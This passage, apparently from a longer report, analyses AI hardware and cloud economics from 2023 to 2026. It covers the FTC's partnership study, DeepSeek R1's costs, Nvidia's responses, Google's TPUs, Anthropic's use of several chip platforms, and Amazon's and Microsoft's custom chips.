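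FTC staff then listed possible effects on competition. A cloud company might keep scarce computing from labs it had not invested in. Spending commitments and software written for one company's chips might make it hard for a lab to leave its cloud provider. The staff presented these as matters to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, voted to publish the report but objected to this section. In the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak joined, he called the section speculation from a quick and narrow study and advised readers to skip it.

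Both OpenAI and Anthropic now use several clouds, which weakens the concern that labs could not leave their cloud providers. The concern about spending commitments looks stronger, because those commitments have grown from a few billion dollars to more than a hundred billion.

Microsoft defended its partnership with OpenAI, saying it had produced one of the most successful AI start-ups and a wave of investment and innovation. Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment, and OpenAI did not immediately respond, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025). The companies had said more when the inquiry began. Fortune (2024) quoted Nadella arguing that partnerships were a way to compete with "players who are vertically integrated", evidently meaning Google. Google said it hoped the study would "shine a bright light" on companies less open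 than its own cloud.

British regulators looked at several of the same partnerships and closed their inquiries without blocking any. As of August 2025, it was still uncertain whether the new American administration would use the FTC's findings, according to Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025).

### The "no moat" memo

While the cloud companies were paying for access to models, a Google researcher argued in an internal memo that no company's models would stay ahead. The research firm SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo in May 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI". In business, a moat is a lasting protection against competitors.

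The memo's main evidence was what had happened to LLaMA, a Meta language model whose weights had leaked onto the internet in March. Within weeks, volunteers had adapted it to follow instructions and run on a laptop. A technique called LoRA helped make this cheap by reducing how many numbers had to be trained. Suppose one of a model's grids of weights has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them, while LoRA keeps them fixed and trains two thin grids, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is added to the original. Together, the thin grids contain about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

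In the memo, the researcher argued that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. Small models also improved faster because people could try a new idea in a day. The researcher recommended that Google publish more of its own work and build on what volunteers produced, as Meta could.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, confirmed that the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions. Other objections concerned its evidence. The volunteers had not paid for the most expensive step, since Meta had trained the largest LLaMA model on 2,048 Nvidia A100s for about three weeks. The small models were also not as good as they seemed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, published the same month, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, trained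 open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70% of the results as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models had mostly copied ChatGPT's confident style, and they improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge and other skills missing from the training examples.

The claim that models are easy to copy only partly supports Teece's case for owning chips and data centres. If a good model could run on a laptop, computing would also be less scarce, and Google's main remaining advantage would be its access to users.

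OpenAI's lead was temporary. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and about a year later Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers without knowing which is which. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version came close to GPT-4's successors on many tests and was free to download. Meta had trained that version on more than 16,000 H100s.

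## 2025: cheap rival models and leading models built on custom chips

At the start of 2025, many investors believed that the leading American labs would stay well ahead of cheaper imitators and that building a leading model required Nvidia's GPUs. In January, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best product at a small fraction of its price. In November, Google released a model trained on its own chips that beat its rivals on many tests.

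### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024. The model wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered, which made it much better at mathematics and programming. OpenAI hid the full chains from users and did not publish its method. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, on January 20, 2025, and let anyone download its weights.

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, its ordinary language model, using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, had the model write 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program checked the final result, and for code, it ran a set of tests. The software then compared each answer's score with the rest of its group:

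advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, and the others score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The usual method needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek avoided the expense of that network by using the group average instead.

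This training alone raised the score of a first version of the model from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. DeepSeek then added more rounds of training, partly because the first version's output mixed languages and was hard to read.

| | R1 | OpenAI's o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
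| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |
| Price per million output tokens | $2.20 | $60 |

DeepSeek reported scores for both models on 11 measures, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably a little better overall, since labs tend to choose tests that favour their own models. It attributed the 27-fold price difference mostly to OpenAI's large margins, because DeepSeek seemed to be charging little more than its costs. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, in December, so DeepSeek had caught up with what OpenAI was selling but was still behind its latest research.

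### What the $6 million paid for

Newspapers widely reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million. The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and covers V3, the model R1 was built on. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours used in the final training run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. A later version of the R1 paper gave the cost of R1's additional training, calculated the same way.

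| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts, and fine-tuning | 124,000 | $248,000 |
| R1: reinforcement learning and data preparation | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for training V3 are believable. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so it needs about one-eighteenth of the arithmetic it would need if it used them all. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI calculated that DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs could have done this in 55 days at only 23% of their peak speed. Epoch found no sign that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and instead wondered why the run had taken so long.

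But the sum leaves out salaries, data, earlier research and failed experiments, as the DeepSeek report acknowledges. It is also based on renting the GPUs. Buying 2,048 of them at $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia GPUs of the H100's generation, and put their server spending at about $1.6 billion.

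Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar point in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train", so the fair comparison was between millions and tens of millions of dollars, and that the billions American labs spent went on everything else. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was about a year newer than the best American models, and he estimated that its lower ability accounted for roughly another twofold difference in training cost, so an eightfold saving would have been normal. Amodei had reasons to play down a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China, and his figure for DeepSeek's GPUs came from the same research firm as Patel and colleagues' estimate. The rest of his argument has held up well, since prices for a given level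 of ability kept falling.

DeepSeek's R1 showed that a lab with good engineers and roughly a billion dollars of hardware could match a new kind of model within about four months. It did not show that a lab could manage without Nvidia, because DeepSeek trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules.

### Nvidia's worst day and best year

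On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17%, cutting the company's market value by $589 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*. Other outlets put the loss at $593 billion. Either figure was more than double the previous one-day record for any company, which Nvidia had set the September before. Broadcom, Google's partner in designing custom chips, fell by more than 10% on the same day. Its shares should have risen if investors had expected custom chips to replace GPUs. Investors seem instead to have feared that AI would need fewer chips of every kind.

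Within days, Patel and colleagues reported that the price of renting H100s had risen. People often explained this with the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. A fall in price raises total spending only if use grows by a larger factor. If the price of a token falls to a quarter of what it was, customers must use more than four times as many tokens for a cloud company to earn more from them.

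Reasoning models made growth of that size plausible. A model that writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer generates 41 times as many tokens as one that answers directly. Even if the cost of a token fell tenfold, each answer would still cost about four times as much. Jensen Huang told investors in February that such models could use 100 times more computing, according to Computer Weekly's *Nvidia CEO claims reasoning models will boost GPU demand*. Huang had an interest in saying so because Nvidia sells the chips, but Nvidia (2026) did report that revenue rose 65% to $215.9 billion in the fiscal year that began on the day of the crash.

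Nvidia's gross margin for the year fell from 75.0% to 71.1%. About half of the drop came from a $4.5 billion charge for chips that the American government had stopped it from selling to China, and the margin was back at 75.0% by the last quarter. Neither cheap models nor custom chips had yet forced Nvidia to accept lower margins.

DeepSeek was short of computing power. It kept its own service cheap by having each GPU serve a very large batch of users at once, which made them wait longer. SemiAnalysis saw this as a deliberate choice to save GPUs for research. Other companies downloaded R1 and ran it faster than DeepSeek did. A lab could therefore give away a model as good as o1, and most of the business of running it would go to companies that had the chips.

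### Ironwood and Gemini 3

Google announced its seventh TPU, Ironwood, in April 2025 and made it generally available to cloud customers in November. Data Center Dynamics reported that Google described it as the first TPU designed specifically for inference, although the original TPU could only run inference. Google also offered Ironwood for training.

| | Ironwood | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 4,614 | about 4,500 |
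| High-bandwidth memory | 192 GB | about 190 GB |
| Memory speed | 7.4 TB a second | 8 TB a second |
| Accelerators in the largest directly linked group | 9,216 | 72 |

The two chips had nearly equal published specifications, and Google was no longer a generation behind in memory, as it had been with its first TPU. They differ much more in how they connect to other chips. Nvidia's 72 GPUs all connect to one another through switches at full speed. Each TPU in a large Ironwood system links directly to six neighbours, and data for a distant chip passes through others. Google's design is cheaper to extend to thousands of chips, but it works best when engineers arrange the model so that chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours.

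Some of Google's comparisons overstated Ironwood's advantage. Google Cloud advertised five times the peak speed of Trillium, the previous TPU, but it compared Ironwood's 8-bit speed with Trillium's 16-bit speed. When both chips use 16-bit numbers, Ironwood's peak speed is about two and a half times Trillium's. Google also said that a full Ironwood system had more than 24 times the power of El Capitan, then the fastest supercomputer, but El Capitan's score comes from a test with 64-bit numbers, which take far more circuitry to multiply than 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

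Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on many benchmarks. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, the company trained the model on TPUs. The card does not include the TPU generation, the number of chips, the training time or the cost. Google separately confirmed that it used only TPUs to train and run the model.

This was a milestone mainly to outsiders, because Google had trained every earlier Gemini model on TPUs too, beginning in 2023 with TPU v4 and v5e. Apple had also used more than 8,000 TPUs to train the server model it announced in 2024. The hardware got little attention while Gemini trailed GPT-4. That history weakens the case that Google's chips explain its success. Google already had TPUs when its models lagged, so something else, such as research, data or management, must account for much of the change. The chips did let Google keep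 trying without waiting for a supplier.

Gemini 3 Pro's lead was also short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 six days after Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. Each beat Google's model on some important tests. Google also kept buying GPUs for its cloud. In October, Pichai (2025) presented the choice between Nvidia's chips and TPUs as an advantage of Google's cloud over its competitors.

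### The 78% fall in Gemini's serving cost

In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Sundar Pichai said the company had lowered "Gemini serving unit costs by 78% over 2025", the best-known figure for the benefits of Google's integration. A dollar therefore paid for about 4.5 times as much use at the end of the year as at the start.

Pichai attributed the 78% reduction in unit cost to "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements". Such improvements can produce a reduction that large without any change of chip. If a redesigned model needs half the arithmetic, better software makes each chip 1.5 times as productive, and Google keeps its chips busy 60% of the time instead of 40%, the same chips can do 4.5 times as much work (2 × 1.5 × 1.5), which cuts the unit cost by about 78%. A lab that rents GPUs could make all of these improvements. "Efficiency" might include the move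 to newer TPUs, but Pichai did not break the figure down or define the unit. A shift of traffic towards smaller models could also lower the average cost.

A fall of this size was also not unusual, since it is close to the fourfold yearly gain that Amodei had guessed for the whole industry. Nvidia said that companies running open models on its Blackwell GPUs had cut their costs by up to ten times. That is a best-case figure from the company selling the GPUs, but the companies using them had designed no chips of their own.

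Owning chips could still matter a great deal. Avoiding Nvidia's margin would keep Google's costs lower than they would otherwise be, but would not necessarily make them fall faster, so the benefit would not show up in a yearly percentage decline. Measuring it would require comparing the full cost of running the same model, equally well tuned, on TPUs and on GPUs. Google has that information but has not published it. Alphabet planned to invest $175–185 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, so cheaper answers had not reduced its need for hardware.

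### Three contracts for custom chips

Orders from other companies were better evidence that custom chips could compete than Google's use of its own chips, because Google had a strong incentive to make them work. Three large agreements received wide news coverage in the autumn of 2025.

| Agreement | Size | Firm by the end of 2025 | Still conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Google, October 23 | Up to 1 million TPUs; over 1 gigawatt of capacity in 2026 | $21 billion of orders for Ironwood systems | How much of the million Anthropic would use |
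| Anthropic and Amazon, Project Rainier, running by October 29 | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips | Chips installed and in use | Growth to more than 1 million chips |
| OpenAI and Broadcom, October 13 | 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, by the end of 2029 | Joint design work and a signed term sheet | Price, volume and financing |

**Project Rainier** was the most concrete of the three. Amazon announced it in December 2024, and less than a year later Anthropic was using the machines, many of them at a new site in Indiana. Amazon joined the Trainium2 chips in groups of 64, each of which worked like one large computer. The number of chips makes the project look larger than it was, because one Ironwood has about 3.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of one Trainium2. By that measure, 500,000 Trainium2s are roughly equal to 140,000 Ironwoods.

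Anthropic said the TPU agreement was worth tens of billions of dollars. Pichai told investors that Anthropic had "shared plans to access up to 1 million TPUs", which is not a commitment to the full number. The firmest evidence came in December, when Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, identified Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order for complete Ironwood TPU systems and said it had since ordered $11 billion more for late 2026. Anthropic would therefore buy some TPUs as hardware from Broadcom, Google's design partner, and rent others through Google's cloud.

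OpenAI's agreement, for 10 gigawatts, was by far the largest in planned capacity. A million TPUs use a little over a gigawatt, or somewhat more than a kilowatt each including cooling and networks, so that much power could run several million accelerators. But OpenAI had no finished chip. It planned to install the first ones in the second half of 2026, and Tan warned investors in December 2025 not to expect much revenue from the deal in 2026.

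These deals were between companies with existing ties. Google and Amazon both owned part of Anthropic, and OpenAI had helped to design the chip it was buying. Even so, Anthropic competed with Google and OpenAI at the top of the model rankings and would have risked falling behind if it had trained on bad hardware to please its shareholders. Its commitments to Google and Amazon grew several times larger in 2026.

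### One Claude on three kinds of chip

By 2025 Anthropic was serving Claude on TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs at the same time, without customers knowing which type of chip processed their requests. The same model can run on all three because its weights are numbers that any of them can multiply, but most of the software around the weights has to change for each type of chip.

Engineers first have to divide the model among chips with different amounts of memory. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights would need at least three Ironwoods, six Trainium2s or seven H100s, plus memory for users' conversations. Engineers then write or tune the most important routines separately for each chip, using CUDA for Nvidia's, XLA for Google's and Neuron for Amazon's. Finally, they have to check that all three versions give answers of the same quality, and repeat much of this work for every new model.

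After users complained about Claude's answers in August and September 2025, Anthropic found three overlapping faults, two of which affected TPUs. A wrong setting on some TPU servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other TPU fault, which was harder to find, came from mixing number formats. To choose the next token, a model scores every candidate and picks from those near the top. Claude calculated the scores in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler had switched some later steps to 32-bit numbers because the TPU handled those faster. Scores of 12.51 and 12.52 both round to 12.5 in Google's 16-bit format, so a 16-bit step can treat them as tied while a 32-bit step ranks one above the other. When the steps ranked tokens differently, the program sometimes dropped the most likely one.

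Anthropic's engineers removed an earlier workaround when they thought they had fixed the cause, which exposed a second error in a fast, approximate routine for finding the top scores. They replaced that routine with an exact but slightly slower one. The faults affected each platform differently, so some users saw bad answers while others saw none, and the reports seemed contradictory for weeks.

Supporting another kind of chip makes financial sense only for a large buyer, and a small lab would do better to stay on one platform. Suppose a lab needs 50 more engineers, at $1 million a year each, to support a chip that makes computing 10% cheaper. The lab breaks even when it moves $500 million a year of work to the new chip. Anthropic was spending enough to justify the expense. Using several suppliers also gave it capacity it could not have found from one, and a real alternative when negotiating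 with each.

### How Nvidia responded

Nvidia responded with investment as well as new chips. On September 22, 2025, it announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia would invest in stages, as OpenAI brought each gigawatt into service. By December, the companies had not signed a final agreement. In February 2026, Nvidia agreed instead to invest $30 billion in OpenAI as part of a larger funding round.

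Nvidia also pursued Anthropic, the largest outside user of custom chips. On November 18, the day Google released Gemini 3, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia had also begun licensing NVLink, which connects its GPUs, for use with other companies' chips, so it could earn money from servers whose accelerators it had not made. In December, Amazon said it would support NVLink in a future Trainium chip.

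A week after Gemini 3 came out, The Information reported that Meta was in talks to spend billions of dollars on TPUs, including some for its own data centres from 2027. Nvidia's shares fell, and the company replied on social media that it was "delighted by Google's success" but was "a generation ahead of the industry" and had the only platform that ran every AI model everywhere. The claim to be a generation ahead is hard to reconcile with Ironwood's specifications. Nvidia's argument about flexibility was stronger, because an owner of GPUs can rent them to almost any AI company, whereas TPUs had few experienced users outside Google and Anthropic.

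By February 2026 Nvidia had announced that Meta would install millions of its Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, but neither company published the price. Meta may have used the TPU talks to get better terms, as the bargaining theory would predict, or it may have wanted as many chips as it could get.

On December 24, Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip start-up Groq, reportedly for about $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's September valuation. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, joined Nvidia with other senior staff. Ross had worked on the first TPU and had publicly criticized Nvidia's hold over chip buyers.

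Groq's chip keeps a model's weights in small, very fast memory on the processor. Each chip holds only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of weights needs more than 300 of them. But the chips generate tokens very quickly for each user, and they need neither high-bandwidth memory nor the advanced packaging that had limited the supply of GPUs. The deal gave Nvidia a design for the part of AI computing where specialised chips threatened it most.

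Nvidia called the licence non-exclusive, and Groq continued as a separate company. Critics saw an acquisition arranged to avoid a merger review, and Nvidia's accounts partly support this view. Nvidia paid out $13.0 billion for Groq in that quarter, and its goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of a business's identifiable assets, rose by $15.6 billion over the year. Nvidia spent only $1.5 billion in cash on its other acquisitions, so it must have accounted for much of the Groq deal as the purchase of a business.

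### Circular financing

Nvidia's investments in its own customers raised the same question of circular spending as the cloud companies' stakes in AI labs. Critics, including the investors Michael Burry and Jim Chanos, compared Nvidia's deals to those of Lucent, an American equipment maker that lent heavily to telephone companies in the late 1990s and suffered large losses when many of them failed. AMD had made a similar deal in October 2025 with OpenAI, which agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD granted OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for a cent each as OpenAI met certain targets.

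Huang had estimated that Nvidia would receive about $35 billion of the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity. Under the planned OpenAI deal, Nvidia would invest $10 billion per gigawatt in return for shares. At a 75% margin, its chips would cost about $9 billion to make. If the shares kept their value, Nvidia would have sold the equipment at full price. If they became worthless, it would in effect have sold $35 billion of equipment for $25 billion, still well above cost. The investment therefore works like a discount of up to 29% that Nvidia gives only if the customer fails. It also leaves the list price unchanged for everyone else, which is useful to Nvidia because its largest customers are all designing alternatives.

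In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia denied depending on this kind of financing and said that the companies it backed raised most of their capital elsewhere. Its accounts mostly support the denial for 2025. Nvidia spent $17.5 billion on stakes in private companies in fiscal 2026, equal to 8% of its revenue, so even if all of that money had come back as orders, 92% of its sales would have had another source. The trend is less reassuring, because the share was about 1% the year before and reached 19% in the final quarter.

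The more serious risk was that OpenAI's users might never pay enough to cover what it had ordered. In November Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year, and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of 2025. Much of the commitment was conditional, which protected OpenAI if growth slowed, but suppliers already building factories and data centres to meet its orders had less protection.

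## 2026: cloud companies take their chips to outside customers

At the end of 2025, a company that wanted TPUs or Trainium chips almost always had to rent them through Google's or Amazon's cloud. The main exception was Anthropic, which had ordered complete Ironwood systems from Broadcom. In 2026 Google made selling TPUs a regular part of its business, and Amazon announced that it would start selling Trainium chips in late 2027. Selling chips puts both companies in competition with Nvidia, and some of the most likely buyers are labs whose models compete with Google's and Amazon's.

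### Why Google split the TPU in two

In April 2026 Google introduced its eighth-generation TPU as two designs, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference. Chips take years to develop, so the company had to guess in advance what customers would need. Vahdat recalls in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that Google foresaw growing demand for inference several years earlier. The rise of agents strengthened the case for separate chips, because an agent calls a model many times to finish one task and small delays add up. Either chip can do both jobs, but each is less efficient at the job it wasn't designed for.

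| Google's published figures | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | Ironwood (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (trillion operations a second) | 12,600 in 4-bit | 10,100 in 4-bit | 4,614 in 8-bit |
| High-bandwidth memory | 216 GB | 288 GB | 192 GB |
| Memory speed | 6.5 TB a second | 8.6 TB a second | 7.4 TB a second |
| Memory on the processor itself | 128 MB | 384 MB | 128 MB |
| Chips in the largest directly linked group | 9,600 | 1,152 | 9,216 |

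The 8t can do more arithmetic per second, while the 8i has faster memory. A 4-bit weight takes up half a byte, and the chip does one multiplication and one addition with it for each token, or four operations per byte per token. The 8t can do about 1,930 operations in the time it needs to fetch one byte, so it must process about 480 tokens together to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training does this easily because thousands of tokens pass through the model at once. In decoding, each user usually supplies one token at a time, and grouping hundreds of users makes all of them wait. The 8i needs only about 290 tokens, so less of its arithmetic capacity sits idle on small batches. Its larger on-chip memory also holds more of the saved results from a long conversation, which the chip would otherwise have to fetch again.

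The two chips also have different networks. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. These may sit on any chip in the system, so data often has to travel far. In a torus of 1,024 chips arranged 8 by 8 by 16, the longest route goes halfway round each ring, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes how the 8i cuts this to seven. Four chips share a board, eight boards form a group, and optical switches link the groups. Google kept the torus for the 8t because training depends more on exchanges between neighbouring chips.

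### What the stated gains over Ironwood mean

Google says the 8t does up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as Ironwood, and the 8i up to 80% more inference per dollar. Google did not name the models it tested, and the figures depend on the prices it sets for both generations.

A change of number format may explain much of the training figure. The 8t's peak speed with 4-bit numbers is 2.7 times Ironwood's with 8-bit numbers. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, the 4-bit format doubles the speed of the chip's matrix units, so the 8t's 8-bit peak should be about 6,300 trillion operations a second, or 1.4 times Ironwood's. The change also helps explain Google's claim of nearly three times the computing power per linked group. A lab gets the full benefit only if it can train with 4-bit numbers without harming the model, which is harder than running a finished model with them.

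The main memory of the 8i, the inference chip, is only 16% faster than Ironwood's, so most of the 80% gain must come from the on-chip memory, the network, 4-bit arithmetic or a lower price. Google's engineers say the gain applies particularly to fast answers from large mixture-of-experts models. A customer whose model fits on one chip should expect a smaller gain, because it has little use for a better network.

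In TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* (2026), the analyst Carvalho said that chips that use memory efficiently could help a vendor avoid supply problems during the memory shortage. This is plausible for on-chip memory, but each TPU 8i needs 50% more high-bandwidth memory than an Ironwood TPU.

It is unclear how many customers have been able to try the new chips. Vahdat promised general availability by the end of 2026. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, held in July, Pichai (2026) listed both chips among the accelerators Google offered. Yet in mid-November Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still marked them "Coming soon", and Ironwood was the newest TPU that cloud customers could order. Google may have given selected customers early access.

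On November 9, Google announced two more versions, also marked as coming soon. The 8i Max puts two chips on one package for work with very long texts. The 8tx is for confidential inference at governments and regulated companies, and for small training jobs.

### TPUs in other companies' buildings

Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) that it would start delivering TPUs to select customers' own data centres. Sundar Pichai gave the example of trading firms, which run demanding AI programs and wanted the hardware on their own premises. Some leading AI labs wanted the same.

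Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, described a TPU system as a single unit made up of hardware, compilers and other software, and optical networking. Google makes money from these systems in three ways, including renting them out through its cloud and selling them directly to customers, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

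Google also supplies TPUs to other companies that rent out computing. In May 2026, Google and the investment firm Blackstone announced a new company that would do this, with $5 billion of equity from Blackstone and a plan for 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. By October, Google had also announced a partnership with Oracle, which has its own cloud, and an agreement with the infrastructure provider Crux AI (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). These arrangements let Google deploy TPUs without having to find or power the buildings itself. They also make TPU software less risky for customers to adopt, because they can run it outside Google's cloud.

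Kurian told investors in October that Google had over "100 significant TPU customers". He said these customers start in Google's cloud and that some might later move to their own TPU systems, so the figure is not a count of companies that had bought hardware. On November 9, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) put the total at "nearly 100". Google defined neither figure. The number of customers also gives little idea of chip volume, because one large lab can use more chips than dozens of trading firms and universities combined.

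In April Alphabet expected to record a small share of the revenue from its hardware agreements in 2026 and the vast majority in 2027. By the third quarter Kurian called TPU system sales "a meaningful contributor" to the cloud division's growth, though ordinary cloud services still brought in most of the division's revenue. Hardware revenue will be uneven because Alphabet records it when the chips ship, whereas rental revenue comes in over years.

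Google has also worked to improve TPUs' historically weak support for PyTorch. TorchTPU, an open-source program that Google previewed in April, lets researchers run ordinary PyTorch code on TPUs. They can also run it line by line, the feature that first drew many researchers from TensorFlow to PyTorch. A model tuned for Nvidia's GPUs may still need new kernels to run fast on TPUs, but TorchTPU makes it easier to test how fast it runs.

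Google publishes some customers' results. The trading firm Citadel Securities ran research programs two to four times as fast on Ironwood at 30% lower cost, and the driverless-car company Nuro trained models twice as fast for the same money. Google does not specify which machines these customers used before, so the gains could come partly from replacing old hardware.

### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's current chip is Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. Each chip has 144 GB of high-bandwidth memory with a speed of 4.9 TB a second, and can perform up to about 2,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It is smaller than Google's or Nvidia's latest chips, and Amazon links up to 144 Trainium3 chips into one system. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) recall that they once called it "the Amazon Basics TPU", after Amazon's range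 of cheap household goods. At its December 2026 conference, Amazon presented Trainium4 and Trainium3SR, a version of Trainium3 for very fast responses.

Demand is strong but concentrated. Trainium customers' commitments to Amazon exceeded $225 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Belcourt's automated summary of its earnings call. Trainium2 was largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and customers could already reserve Trainium4. Two labs probably account for much of this: Anthropic, which has a long commitment to Amazon's cloud, and OpenAI, which agreed in February to use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. In 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Anthropic's work on Project Rainier was building Trainium's credibility with other customers, according to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*. OpenAI's agreement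 supports his claim, though it was part of a deal in which Amazon also made a large investment in OpenAI.

Amazon (2026) said its chip business had an annual revenue rate above $20 billion in the first quarter. The rate had passed $25 billion by the second quarter, according to *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026). These figures include Graviton, Amazon's main server processor, as well as its AI accelerators. Amazon also estimated that the business would have had annual revenue of $50 billion as a separate company, but that figure depends on what such a company could have charged.

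On the third-quarter call, Jassy said that customers had saved more than $2 billion in three months by using Trainium and Graviton (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). Amazon did not explain how it calculated the savings. At the second quarter's rate, the chip business takes in about $6.3 billion a quarter. If customers would otherwise have paid $2 billion more, or about $8.3 billion, their average saving would be about 24%.

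Graviton alone could produce that saving. Jassy claimed that Graviton does 30–40% more work per dollar than other processors, which makes a given job 23–29% cheaper. The $2 billion is therefore weak evidence that Trainium saves money on AI.

Rental prices are better evidence of demand for Trainium. Jassy said that short-term capacity on the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than it had in the first half of the year. An old chip normally gets cheaper when its successor arrives. But a shortage raises the price of every usable chip, so the higher price suggests that customers can run their models on Trainium but doesn't show that they prefer it.

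Jassy told investors in July that there was a "real chance" Amazon would sell Trainium to data centres it does not operate. In October the company set a date of late 2027. EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) notes that Amazon gave no price, named no customers and did not describe the systems. Like Google, Amazon has tried to make its chips easier to adopt. It released the code of TorchNeuron, which runs existing PyTorch programs on Trainium.

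### The slower programmes

The other large AI companies mostly want custom chips for their own work.

| Company | In service | Announced or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Ironwood and older TPUs | General availability of TPU 8t, 8i, 8tx and 8i Max |
| Amazon | Trainium2 and Trainium3 | Trainium4; sales outside its cloud from late 2027 |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Later generations, without dates |
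| Meta | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400, 450 and 500, with the last two due in 2027 |
| OpenAI | None confirmed | Jalapeño, due for first use by the end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | None | Own design under consideration in April 2026 |

**Microsoft** announced Maia 200 in January 2026, after delays pushed it back from 2025. It started using the chip near Des Moines, Iowa, to run OpenAI's models and its Copilot assistants. Maia 200 largely corrects the worst fault of its predecessor, Maia 100, which was slow memory. It has 216 GB of memory that it can read at 7 TB a second, so reading 50 GB of weights takes about 7 milliseconds, compared with 28 on Maia 100.

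Microsoft said Maia 200 gave 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using, but did not identify that hardware or the workload. It also claimed that Maia 200 was three times as fast as Trainium3 with 4-bit numbers. That format favours Maia most, because Trainium3 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, Maia's published peak speed is about twice Trainium3's. Microsoft says it is already designing later generations of Maia.

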